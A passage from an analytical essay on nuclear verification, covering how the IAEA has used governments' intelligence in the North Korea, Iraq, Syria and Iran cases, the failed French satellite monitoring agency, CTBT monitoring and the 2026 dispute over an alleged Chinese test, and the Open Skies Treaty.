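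Western governments supported Blix. The Group of 77, the main group of developing countries at the United Nations, objected that he would turn the IAEA into something like Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. Its members feared that the agency would give spying a kind of legitimacy and interfere in states' internal affairs. Many also thought the countries that had sold nuclear equipment to Iraq were as responsible as Iraq.

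In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member governments that oversees the agency, reached a compromise that reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional locations. The Board also decided that inspectors should verify whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. However, it did not adopt Blix's call for all members to hand over what they knew about violations. The agency can therefore use intelligence, but no government has to provide any.

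Access to a suspected site depends on the inspected state's agreement with the IAEA. Under Article 73(b) of North Korea's agreement, the agency may make a special inspection, which can extend beyond the usual locations, if it considers the information available from the state inadequate. The article does not mention foreign intelligence, but a tip can help justify a special inspection by giving the agency a reason to doubt that the state's account is complete. Since 1997 states have also been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which allows wider and more routine access, but signing it is voluntary.

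### From a tip to the Board

A tip might be a satellite photograph, a stolen document, or a list of companies that tried to buy parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Tips make up a very small part of the agency's information. In 2014 it received about 700,000 entries a year in states' accounting reports, and around 150 reports of attempted nuclear purchases that suppliers had refused. But the accounting reports cover only material that states have chosen to declare, so inspectors may learn more about a secret programme from a single photograph of an undeclared building than from all of those reports.

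The IAEA has a team of specialists for each inspected country. When a tip comes from a third party, the team judges whether the source is credible and the technical details make sense. It also compares the tip with the state's declarations, inspection results, scientific literature and satellite images the agency buys from companies. Other officials then review the team's reports. According to an IAEA document, some third-party information has proved accurate, and some has lacked credibility.

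If the concern remains after this review, the agency first asks the suspected state about it. Most cases end with an explanation. Otherwise, inspectors may request a visit and take samples. If the state refuses, or the results contradict its account, the Director General can report to the Board. The Board may demand access that it considers "essential and urgent". If it finds non-compliance, Article XII.C of the Statute requires it to inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board may also report that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. Such a report does not mean that the state has diverted material or built a bomb.

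The supplier's need to protect its sources and methods complicates each of these steps. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy coordination at the IAEA, told Gevorgyan (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026) that governments often insist on anonymity and forbid the agency to show their information to the accused state. That state then has to answer an allegation without seeing all the evidence, and cannot, for example, point out a forged signature on a letter it has not been shown.

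Rauf also says that the IAEA by definition cannot independently verify intelligence, so it needs other evidence before it can do more than ask questions. That is true of much intelligence, because inspectors can rarely question a secret informant or trace an intercepted call. But they can check some of the claims based on it. If a government says that a building in another country contained uranium, inspectors can swab the walls, provided that country lets them in.

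### North Korea, 1992–93

The IAEA had its own evidence against North Korea before it used American satellite pictures. Its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how the dispute developed. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. In May, North Korea declared its nuclear material, and inspections began. The country showed inspectors plutonium and liquid waste, and said that both came from a single campaign in 1990 to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means separating plutonium from it.

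Inspectors could test that statement. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in used fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. By July the agency had found that the plutonium and waste did not match each other or the fuel's declared history. North Korea might have separated more plutonium than it admitted, but the agency could not tell whether any extra amount was grams or kilograms.

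Waste from earlier reprocessing might have shown whether North Korea's declaration to the IAEA was accurate. American intelligence had identified two apparent waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that North Korea had tried to disguise. IAEA officials visited one in September 1992 and saw what seemed to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused to let them return and take samples, partly because the site was military and partly because the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

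On 9 February 1993 Blix requested access to both sites under the special-inspection clause. Later that month, officials showed the Board satellite pictures of the waste area. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of recollections from an American national laboratory, an inspector who worked on the case says the early pictures showed the waste area and later ones showed it covered with earth and grass and planted with trees. He says the Board had never before seen such a presentation about a particular state, and that it was enough to win the members' approval. On 25 February the Board adopted without a vote a resolution calling on North Korea to grant access.

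Board members without satellites did not need to rely on the images alone, because the agency's laboratory results also suggested that North Korea had not declared everything. But nobody could confirm what was under the trees without digging. The images strengthened the request for access, which the inspectors hoped would provide proof.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 12 March. It said the United States had fabricated the "intelligence information", and that accepting the inspection would legitimise espionage and begin the full exposure of its military sites. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, formally for refusing inspectors the access they needed, and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its known plutonium programme, but inspectors never took the samples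 they wanted from the two sites.

### Iraq in the 1990s

UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers. After the Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and borrowed many of its experts from governments. From August 1991 the United States also lent it a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. UNSCOM decided what it wanted photographed, but Americans flew the aircraft and processed the film, so the US government also saw the pictures.

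American intelligence helped UN inspectors in Iraq gather evidence that was easy to understand and harder for Iraq to dismiss as an invention than a secret American report. In June 1991 the inspectors used this intelligence to look for calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi guards kept them out of one site and fired warning shots at another, but the inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. In July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme.

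As Iraq continued to conceal material, UNSCOM began to study the people who were hiding it. By the mid-1990s the commission was using equipment and help from several governments to listen to Iraqi security units. Some of the units that hid weapons documents also protected Saddam Hussein, so a recording that helped an inspector find a hidden archive could also help a foreign government find him.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on the Iraqi military for its own purposes, without the commission's knowledge. American officials acknowledged they had helped UNSCOM intercept communications, but said they had done so to defeat Iraqi concealment. UNSCOM had already withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and they never returned.

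Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often when they were close to something it wanted to hide. Later reports showed that a state with real violations to hide could still be right that inspections were being used for other intelligence work. The reports didn't show that the inspectors' findings about Iraqi weapons were false. This use of the inspections also harmed the other members of the United Nations, which had authorised a search for weapons and had not agreed to let one government gather other intelligence through it.

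### Iraq in 2002–03

When inspections resumed in November 2002, Blix led the successor to UNSCOM, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, and Blix insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would not receive its findings in exchange. Security Council Resolution 1441 asked all states to share what they knew and recommend sites for inspection.

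Inspectors could now test on the ground some of the American and British claims that Iraq still had banned weapons. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Blix later said that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services recommended, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite photographs of trucks at an Iraqi munitions site. He presented them as signs that Iraq was clearing the site before an inspection. Blix told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine.

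The IAEA tested two claims about a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The first was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The agency asked for the evidence and received copies of letters in February 2003. Its experts compared them with other documents from Niger's government, and on 7 March the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic. The second claim was that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The agency examined the tubes, Iraqi designs and purchasing records, and found that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

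American-led forces invaded later that month. Their search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The inspectors had been right to doubt the claims, although they had not declared Iraq free of weapons. They had asked for more time because Iraq had not accounted for some of its old chemical and biological material.

The inspectors' work mattered especially to the elected members of the Security Council. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan were all under pressure to support a resolution backing military action, and none of them had intelligence on Iraq comparable to that of the United States. The inspectors gave them an independent account of what the inspections had found. The United States and Britain withdrew the resolution when they could not get enough support, a result that public opinion and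 each country's own interests also influenced. The inspectors gave smaller states grounds to refuse their consent, but they could not prevent the war.

### Syria, 2007–08

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, near the Euphrates in Syria. Israel had shared its information with the United States months earlier, and both believed that the building was an undeclared nuclear reactor, but neither informed the IAEA before the attack. Syria then cleared the ruins and put up another building in their place.

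The United States briefed the agency and published its case only in April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing. It released photographs apparently taken inside the building, which resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. American officials said they had kept silent because disclosure might have led Syria to retaliate and start a wider war. ElBaradei complained that the agency should have received the information in time to verify it, and criticised Israel for using force before the agency could investigate. Inspectors could have examined an intact building in August 2007, if Syria had let them in, but Israel feared that diplomacy would give Syria time to finish the reactor.

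Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused further visits to the site and access to three other places that seemed connected with it. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Security Council took no action.

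The agency tested the American claim as well as it could, and the physical evidence supported it. But the agency could no longer measure the building, so it said only "very likely". In 2025, 18 years after the attack and after a change of government in Damascus, it strengthened the case by reporting that samples from one of the three other places also contained natural uranium particles.

### Iran, up to 2026

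The question of what evidence an accused state may see has been most difficult in Iran's case. From 2005 the United States showed the IAEA documents, reportedly from a laptop computer, that described work on explosives and a missile warhead. Other governments later contributed information. Iran called the documents forgeries. In 2008 the agency reported that it could not give Iran some of the documents because it had been shown them but not given copies. Iran could easily use this as an excuse for not answering, but it also had fair grounds for complaint.

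The agency compared these allegations with procurement records, interviews and its own findings, and in 2011 it judged the information credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards, but it found no credible sign of such work after 2009. This conclusion supported much of what the accusing governments had said about the past, but not claims that a weapons effort was continuing.

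In April 2018, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced that Israeli agents had stolen half a ton of documents from a secret Iranian archive. Israel gave documents from the archive to the IAEA. In September, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that the agency had not asked Iran a single question about them, and named a warehouse in Tehran that he said had held nuclear material. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, replied that the agency took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when it needed to. In early 2019, inspectors took samples at the warehouse and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared.

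The agency next asked to visit two other undeclared places. Iran refused, saying that "merely forwarding some papers" from intelligence services did not entitle the agency to make such a request. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to give access. Russia and China voted against, and seven members abstained, including India, Pakistan and South Africa. Maslov and Ustinov point out that this was the first safeguards resolution the Board had adopted by vote in almost ten years. Iran let inspectors in later that summer, and samples from both places contained uranium particles. Iran later suggested that sabotage might explain some of the contamination. But the agency now had results from its own laboratories, so it did not have to judge the matter on Israel's documents or Iran's denials alone.

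On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, recounts what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, agreed new inspection procedures with Iran in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void in November.

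Rauf told Gevorgyan that people may assume IAEA reports caused the attacks because the attacks followed so soon, but he rejected that interpretation. The order of events doesn't prove that the Board gave Israel a reason to attack. It can still affect whether the next state admits inspectors, because a government that expects to be bombed after an unfavourable report has less reason to help them.

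A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes the situation as of 13 November. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other Iranian facility. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By the agency's calculation, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before June 2025, not far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The agency could no longer confirm that none of Iran's declared material had been diverted.

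The IAEA had also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that inspectors still could not enter it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Without inspections, claims about the missing uranium will come mostly from Iran and the governments that bombed the sites, and other states can't check those claims through the IAEA.

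### Instrument of the informants, or a check on them?

| Case | What governments shared, and when | Limits on sharing | What the agency could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Satellite images of suspected waste sites, during the dispute | Intelligence services controlled the images | Plutonium and waste samples, but not the contents of the sites |
| Iraq, 1990s | U-2 pictures, site information and help with interception, throughout inspections | Governments kept control of much of the equipment and analysis | A great deal on the ground, but not all that its helpers were doing |
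| Iraq, 2002–03 | Suspected sites and documents, before the invasion | Governments chose what to pass on, and gave the Niger letters late | Sites, tubes and letters, often with results that contradicted the claims |
| Syria, 2007–08 | Photographs and analysis, seven months after the bombing | Nothing shared while the building stood | Uranium traces at a cleared site, on one visit |
| Iran, 2005–26 | Documents on weapons work, over many years | Iran could not see or copy all of them | Particles at several sites, but almost nothing at the bombed plants since June 2025 |

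UNSCOM is the best case for critics who see the agencies as instruments of the states that inform them. The United States supplied much of what inspectors needed and apparently took advantage of their presence. Syria also supports the criticism, because Israel and the United States decided that bombing would come before verification and left the IAEA to investigate afterwards. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which adds to the suspicion. Rauf says that after ElBaradei left, people saw his successor as closer to Washington, and that this impression is hard to remove.

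Iraq in 2002–03 is the best evidence that inspectors can use a great power's intelligence and still judge it independently. They used American information, and they told the Security Council when it was wrong. They could do so because they had access to the sites, their own experts, and leaders willing to contradict the agency's largest contributor. Iran between 2019 and 2020 also supports this view, even though the samples there strengthened the accuser's case, because an independent agency should accept or reject American and Israeli claims according to the evidence.

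North Korea fits neither view neatly. Inspectors found the discrepancy through their own measurements, then learned from American intelligence where evidence to explain it might be buried. Maslov and Ustinov go too far in arguing that third-party information was the basis of almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance, listing Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In Romania a new government revealed what its predecessor had done, and Libya disclosed its own programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Inspectors often learned from intelligence where to look, but a tip that starts an investigation is different from the evidence the Board uses to decide.

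The agency depends more on intelligence from governments when its inspectors have less access. Inspectors who can enter a building need a government's photograph only to find it, but if they can't enter, the photograph may be all they have to show the Board. An accused state that refuses access keeps its secrets, but it also makes the agency more dependent on the intelligence services the state objects to.

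### What non-aligned states still object to

The old objections returned after 2012, when the IAEA began to speak more often of planning inspections around everything it knew about a state. Many members wanted to know how the agency used intelligence in this planning, and its 2014 document was partly a response. In a paper for the 2020 review conference of the NPT, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the treaty urged the agency to avoid "ultra vires acts", meaning acts beyond its legal powers. It also insisted that voluntary confidence-building steps must not become legal duties. For the 2026 conference, the group cited the need for the agency to consult a state closely when designing inspections there.

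These states have a practical reason to care about procedure. A smaller state may have to vote on a neighbour's case with little evidence except the IAEA's report, and might one day be accused itself. It benefits when inspectors discover a secret weapons programme nearby, but it also needs some assurance that a hostile government can't cause it trouble by sending the IAEA false documents.

Russia has proposed that the agency use third-party information in planning inspections and drawing conclusions only if it is ready to defend that information openly before its members. The United States has said that such Russian efforts would undermine the agency's ability to use all the information it has. The proposal would make accusations easier to answer, but it would also exclude many tips whose providers demand secrecy, and a state could learn from an open debate that it should empty a building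 before inspectors arrived. Russia also has its own interests in the matter, having voted against the 2020 resolution on Iran.

The evidence from these cases would better fit a narrower rule, under which the agency could use a secret tip to decide where to look but would rest any public finding on samples, records and statements that the accused state can examine and answer. The rule would not help where inspectors have no access. The Board would then have to judge the refusal of access, as it did with North Korea, and a state can refuse out of guilt, fear of spying or both.

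Even a careful agency can only test the claims that governments bring to it. Israel gave the IAEA documents about Iran, but it has never joined the NPT and does not accept the same inspections. If a government with satellites does not report a friendly state's hidden plant, inspectors may have no reason to look for it.

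## Could the means of verification be shared?

Governments tried several times to give smaller states evidence that was independent of both the superpowers' intelligence services and the inspected states' declarations. In 1978 France proposed an international agency with its own satellites, but nobody built it. Sweden and other countries designed a seismic network that grew into the worldwide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members photograph one another from aircraft and share the pictures. It worked for almost two decades, until the United States and Russia left.

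### France's plan for a satellite agency

French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency on 25 May 1978, at the first UN special session on disarmament. A few days later the Government explained the plan in a memorandum, pointing out that two countries collected the information from observation satellites and could look wherever they chose. France wanted to put satellite observation "at the service of the international community".

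Any member of the United Nations could join the agency, which would grow in three stages. It would begin with a centre for interpreting pictures supplied by the states that owned satellites. Next it would build ground stations to receive data directly from those states' satellites, and finally it would have satellites of its own. France chose this order because satellites were expensive and the agency's work would increase gradually. But this order meant the agency would need American and Soviet help from the start.

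The agency would help to verify arms control agreements, though for an existing treaty it could start only if all the parties accepted its offer. It would also investigate when a state had good reason to believe that another was breaking an agreement or endangering its security, but only with the consent of the suspected state. The Security Council could also request an investigation, but any permanent member could veto the request. The superpowers, meanwhile, had been photographing other countries for almost twenty years without asking anyone's permission.

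Most governments liked the idea. The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study it, with 18 abstentions (Dorn, *Peacekeeping Satellites*, 1987). The abstentions came from the Soviet bloc and the United States. Thirty-eight governments then sent their views, which the Secretary-General published in *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). Austria complained that nearly all states could not observe the nuclear forces that threatened them, while the owners of those forces could check each other. It also hoped that an independent agency could correct a superpower that misread its own intelligence during a crisis. The Netherlands thought the agency would help treaty parties that could not launch satellites. Romania wanted the most heavily armed countries to lend the agency satellites free of charge, and the results to go to all states and the public.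 Spain warned that the agency would not be fully effective until it had its own satellites, rockets and launch bases.

Only the United States and Cuba opposed the plan in their replies. The Soviet Union did not send one.

### What the UN experts found

The Secretary-General appointed a group of government experts from countries including France, India, Tunisia, Colombia and Yugoslavia. Neither superpower provided an expert. In their preliminary report, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979), the experts concluded that the agency would need wide-area pictures with a resolution of about 3 to 5 metres to find large weapons and installations, and close-up pictures with a resolution of about half a metre to identify most types of weapon. Civilian satellites could not yet take either kind of picture, although the experts expected them to catch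 up with the military wide-area satellites. Only a few governments owned satellites that could take the close-up pictures.

The experts thought satellites could not verify compliance with the Sea-Bed Treaty. For the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT, they thought satellite pictures could only supplement other evidence, so the agency would have to work with organisations such as the IAEA.

The experts' final report, the United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981), judged the staged plan technically feasible. It also found nothing in international law to stop an international organisation from monitoring the Earth by satellite. Keeley, who later studied how such organisations could use commercial satellite pictures, saw no reason to think the law had changed.

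The technology chapter of *Peacekeeping Satellites* gives the experts' cost estimates. An interpretation centre with 205 to 285 staff would cost 25 to 30 million dollars at 1980 prices, excluding any fees for the pictures. Ten ground stations would cost another 60 to 80 million to build and about 20 million a year to run. The satellites would cost far more, from 500 million for a minimal system to 3 billion for an ideal one, and the agency would have to replace each satellite every two or three years. The experts expected the whole system to cost well under 1 per cent of the world's annual arms spending, while the United States had said the agency might cost as much as the entire United Nations. Both comparisons could be right, because governments spent hundreds of times more on their armed forces than on the UN.

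### Why the superpowers said no

The United States explained its objections to the agency in April 1979. If members had to agree unanimously on what the satellites should observe, the agency would soon be paralysed, but few states would let a majority vote decide matters that affected their own security. Members would also quarrel over who could see the pictures. Many of them would not be parties to the treaty in question, and rules restricting access would probably be impossible to enforce. American officials added that interpreting a photograph often requires information from other sources, which the agency would lack. The agency might also spend heavily on satellites before knowing what future treaties would require them to observe.

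The most damaging objection concerned the agency's early years, when France's plan depended on raw satellite pictures from other states. The United States did not expect any state to hand over raw pictures it needed for its own verification, since they could reveal how good its satellites were and help others evade them. Without these pictures, the agency would have had to start with the most expensive part of the plan, with no experience and no help from the two countries that knew the most about satellites.

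Soviet officials argued that a monitoring body with no particular disarmament measure to monitor would "simply create the appearance of doing something". The Soviet Union abstained when the General Assembly voted on the idea in 1978 and 1979. In 1982 it voted against a French resolution on practical arrangements for the agency, which passed by 126 votes to 9. The United States and ten other countries abstained.

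SIPRI attributed the opposition mainly to the two leading space powers' wish to keep their dominance. That is probably right, but several of the American objections would have been just as serious if a neutral country had made them. Although a large majority in the General Assembly could ask for a study, it could not make either superpower share its photographs.

The idea survived the Cold War but made no further progress. Hashimoto's *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (1994) proposed reviving the agency to help settle regional conflicts, using both civilian and military satellites. The closest equivalent that governments built is a centre in Spain, which the Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened in the early 1990s to interpret satellite pictures for its members. The European Union later took it over. The centre resembles the first stage of the French plan, but it serves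 a group of friendly governments rather than the whole world.

### Raw pictures or finished judgements

The UN experts also had to decide what the agency should send its members. If it sent pictures without comment, nobody could accuse its staff of slanting the evidence, but countries without trained interpreters could not use them. Every government could read written conclusions, but would have to trust the people who wrote them. The experts preferred a factual report based on the agency's own analysis. If its analysts disagreed, the agency could send more than one interpretation and the data behind them.

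Even a government with few specialists could then have seen where the experts disagreed. But SIPRI doubted that the agency could separate facts from politics. Satellites cannot photograph the whole Earth in fine detail at regular intervals, so somebody has to choose the targets, and a government will want to know why its bases were chosen.

A detailed photograph also shows much more than treaty verification requires. A picture taken to count missile silos might reveal the layout of an air-defence site, or a new factory that interests a commercial rival. To protect such information, the agency would have needed security clearances, encryption and limits on who could see what. The more of these it adopted, the harder it would have been for outsiders to check its conclusions, and they had the same complaint about national intelligence services.

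### A seismic network open to all

Seismologists had much less of this problem. An earthquake in one country shakes instruments in many others, so researchers had long exchanged their recordings. Seismograms are useful for studying the Earth and reveal little of military value apart from explosions. Satellite photography, by contrast, had grown out of military intelligence, which SIPRI called probably the least international field imaginable.

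In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which included American and Soviet scientists, to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. The group organised large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, in which stations in many countries sent data to common centres. Governments could therefore see a version of the system working before they had to agree on a treaty, whereas the satellite agency never had such a trial.

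The CTBT, completed in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the Partial Test Ban Treaty had left legal. Its International Monitoring System uses three technologies besides seismology, because a seismic station alone may miss a test in the air and cannot prove that an underground explosion was nuclear.

| Technology | Planned facilities | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
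| Seismic | 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request | Vibrations in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-frequency pressure waves in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at half of the stations, gases such as xenon |

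The monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is designed to have 337 facilities. By February 2026 the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, had certified 307 of them. Most belong to the countries where they stand, but their data go to the organisation's International Data Centre. Every party has an equal right to the raw recordings and to the centre's lists of events. Governments with their own seismologists can analyse the data themselves, and others can ask the centre for technical help. The treaty leaves it to the parties, rather than the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

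This arrangement deals fairly well with the dilemma that troubled the satellite experts. States receive the raw data and a standard analysis, and many countries have a university department or earthquake service that can check the analysis against the data. For example, to tell an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists compare the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface. An explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the Earth are equally strong. The method is well known and uses no secret information, although it is harder to apply to small events.

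The network still has no satellites. China proposed including some during the negotiations, but other governments thought them too expensive. If another flash like the one in 1979 occurred over a remote ocean, a government without satellites could look for pressure waves, underwater sound and fallout in the shared data, but a great power would probably still hold the record of the flash itself.

### Who may trigger an inspection, and with what evidence?

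Recordings may show that something happened without showing what it was. The CTBT therefore allows on-site inspections, in which a team may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive traces, aftershocks and signs of drilling. Negotiators disagreed strongly about what evidence a government should need to request one.

The United States wanted governments to be able to use evidence from their national technical means when requesting an inspection. Its satellites and other sensors might detect preparations at a test site, or an explosion too small for the international network to detect. China, supported by Pakistan and some others, wanted requests to be based only on data from the shared network. Few states had advanced technical means of their own, and those few could choose what to reveal and whom to accuse. China also feared that inspections would be used as a cover for spying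 on military sites.

Under the compromise in Article IV, a request for an inspection may use data from the international system, relevant technical information from national technical means, or both. A government can therefore request an inspection even if the international system recorded nothing. It must have obtained its information in line with international law, including respect for the sovereignty of other states. The information must also be technical, a condition meant to exclude reports from spies. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed any use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification.

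The negotiators also made inspections harder to obtain. An Executive Council of 51 members, none with a veto, would have to vote on each request within 96 hours. An inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour, which is more than a simple majority of 26 but fewer than the two-thirds majority of 34 that China had wanted. North America and Western Europe hold ten of the seats and Eastern Europe holds seven, so even if all these countries voted together, they would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, the Middle East or Latin America.

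Smaller states gain a good deal from this rule. If the United States wants an inspection based on its own intelligence, it has to persuade many governments that lack such intelligence, which gives it a reason to show them more than it otherwise would. Those governments can also compare its claims with the network's recordings before they vote. Requesting an inspection is still easier for a country with satellites, which can present evidence that nobody else has, than for one that must rely on what everybody has already seen.

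It is uncertain how much an inspection would find. In 1985 SIPRI thought the value of inspections for a test ban was highly questionable, because a deep enough shaft can keep radioactive gas from reaching the surface. An explosion that no instrument detected would not lead to an inspection. SIPRI saw a possible use for inspectors only where instruments had detected an event that analysts could not identify. An event of that kind became the subject of an international dispute in 2026.

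### Did China test a nuclear weapon in June 2020?

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said that the US government was "aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests", as quoted in NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*, and that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (Piotrowski, 2026), DiNanno claimed that China had hidden the 2020 test by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

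The CTBTO's Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, answered the same day in a statement (CTBTO, 2026). He said that the monitoring system had found no event at that time with the features of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the system could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

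On 11 February, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement when he rejected the American accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that the test had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of about 2.75 (*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Arms Control Today). In a second statement that day, Floyd said that the system had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the level at which it can identify a nuclear explosion, and it was not possible "to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone. News reports, including one in ThePrint, name the station that detected them as PS23 in Kazakhstan, but Floyd mentioned only the network.

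Floyd's two statements are consistent, but they leave different impressions. A reader of the first could easily conclude that the stations had recorded nothing and that the accusation was false. The second made clear that they had recorded something at the minute Yeaw named, in the part of western China where the Lop Nur test site lies, but that nobody could tell from the recordings what it was. Li had relied on the first statement, which was more favourable to China, six days before the second appeared.

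A rough calculation shows why such a small signal does not settle the matter. For explosions in hard rock at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, seismologists found this relation between magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

By this formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of only about 5 tonnes. But in an American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966, decoupling reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. If China had achieved the same reduction, an explosion of nearly 400 tonnes could have looked like one of 5 tonnes. The formula is based on much larger explosions, and a cavity at Lop Nur might work less well, so the calculation shows only that the American claim is possible. A small earthquake or a mine blast could also produce a signal of this size. SIPRI expected decoupling to be of very little practical use to a state trying to cheat.

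The evidence made public so far does not prove that China tested. The American government may have intelligence that makes a stronger case, but other governments cannot judge it without seeing it. They also have reason to be wary of the accuser's motives. As Arms Control Today notes, DiNanno brought up the alleged tests immediately after mentioning President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would start testing again on an equal basis with other countries. China has just as strong an interest in denying a test, whether or not one took place.

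Smaller states were nevertheless better informed than they had been in 1979. They had an official record, from an organisation that most of them belong to, of when and roughly where the ground had shaken. The record confirmed part of the American account but did not settle the most important part. Their own seismologists could also examine the recordings.

Floyd pointed out that the treaty provides ways to deal with disputed claims and smaller explosions, but that nobody can use them until it enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named states, nine of which have not ratified it. The nine include both China, which was accused, and the United States, which accused it, so both are helping to prevent the inspection that might have tested the claim. Even a prompt inspection would have been difficult to site, because Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart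 and no inspection area may stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The requesting state would have had to choose one location or find a more precise estimate. By 2026, aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases from June 2020 would have been gone for years.

### Open Skies

President Eisenhower first proposed Open Skies in 1955, but Dorn recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a "bald espionage plot". In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed a new version for the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. They signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and it entered into force in January 2002. It eventually had 34 parties, from Canada to Russia.

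Each party had to accept a set number of flights over its territory every year. The number was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus combined, 12 each for Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Turkey, Canada and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. A party could make as many flights over others as it had to accept, although the parties negotiated the actual allocation each year. Several countries could also carry out a flight together, which helped those without a suitable aircraft.

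The country making the flight gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and submitted its route at least 24 hours before take-off. This gave the host time to hide a truck or a small missile, but not an airfield or a tank division. The host could object to a route on grounds of air safety, but could not close an area because it was militarily sensitive. The host also put its own officials on board and could insist that the visitors use one of its aircraft.

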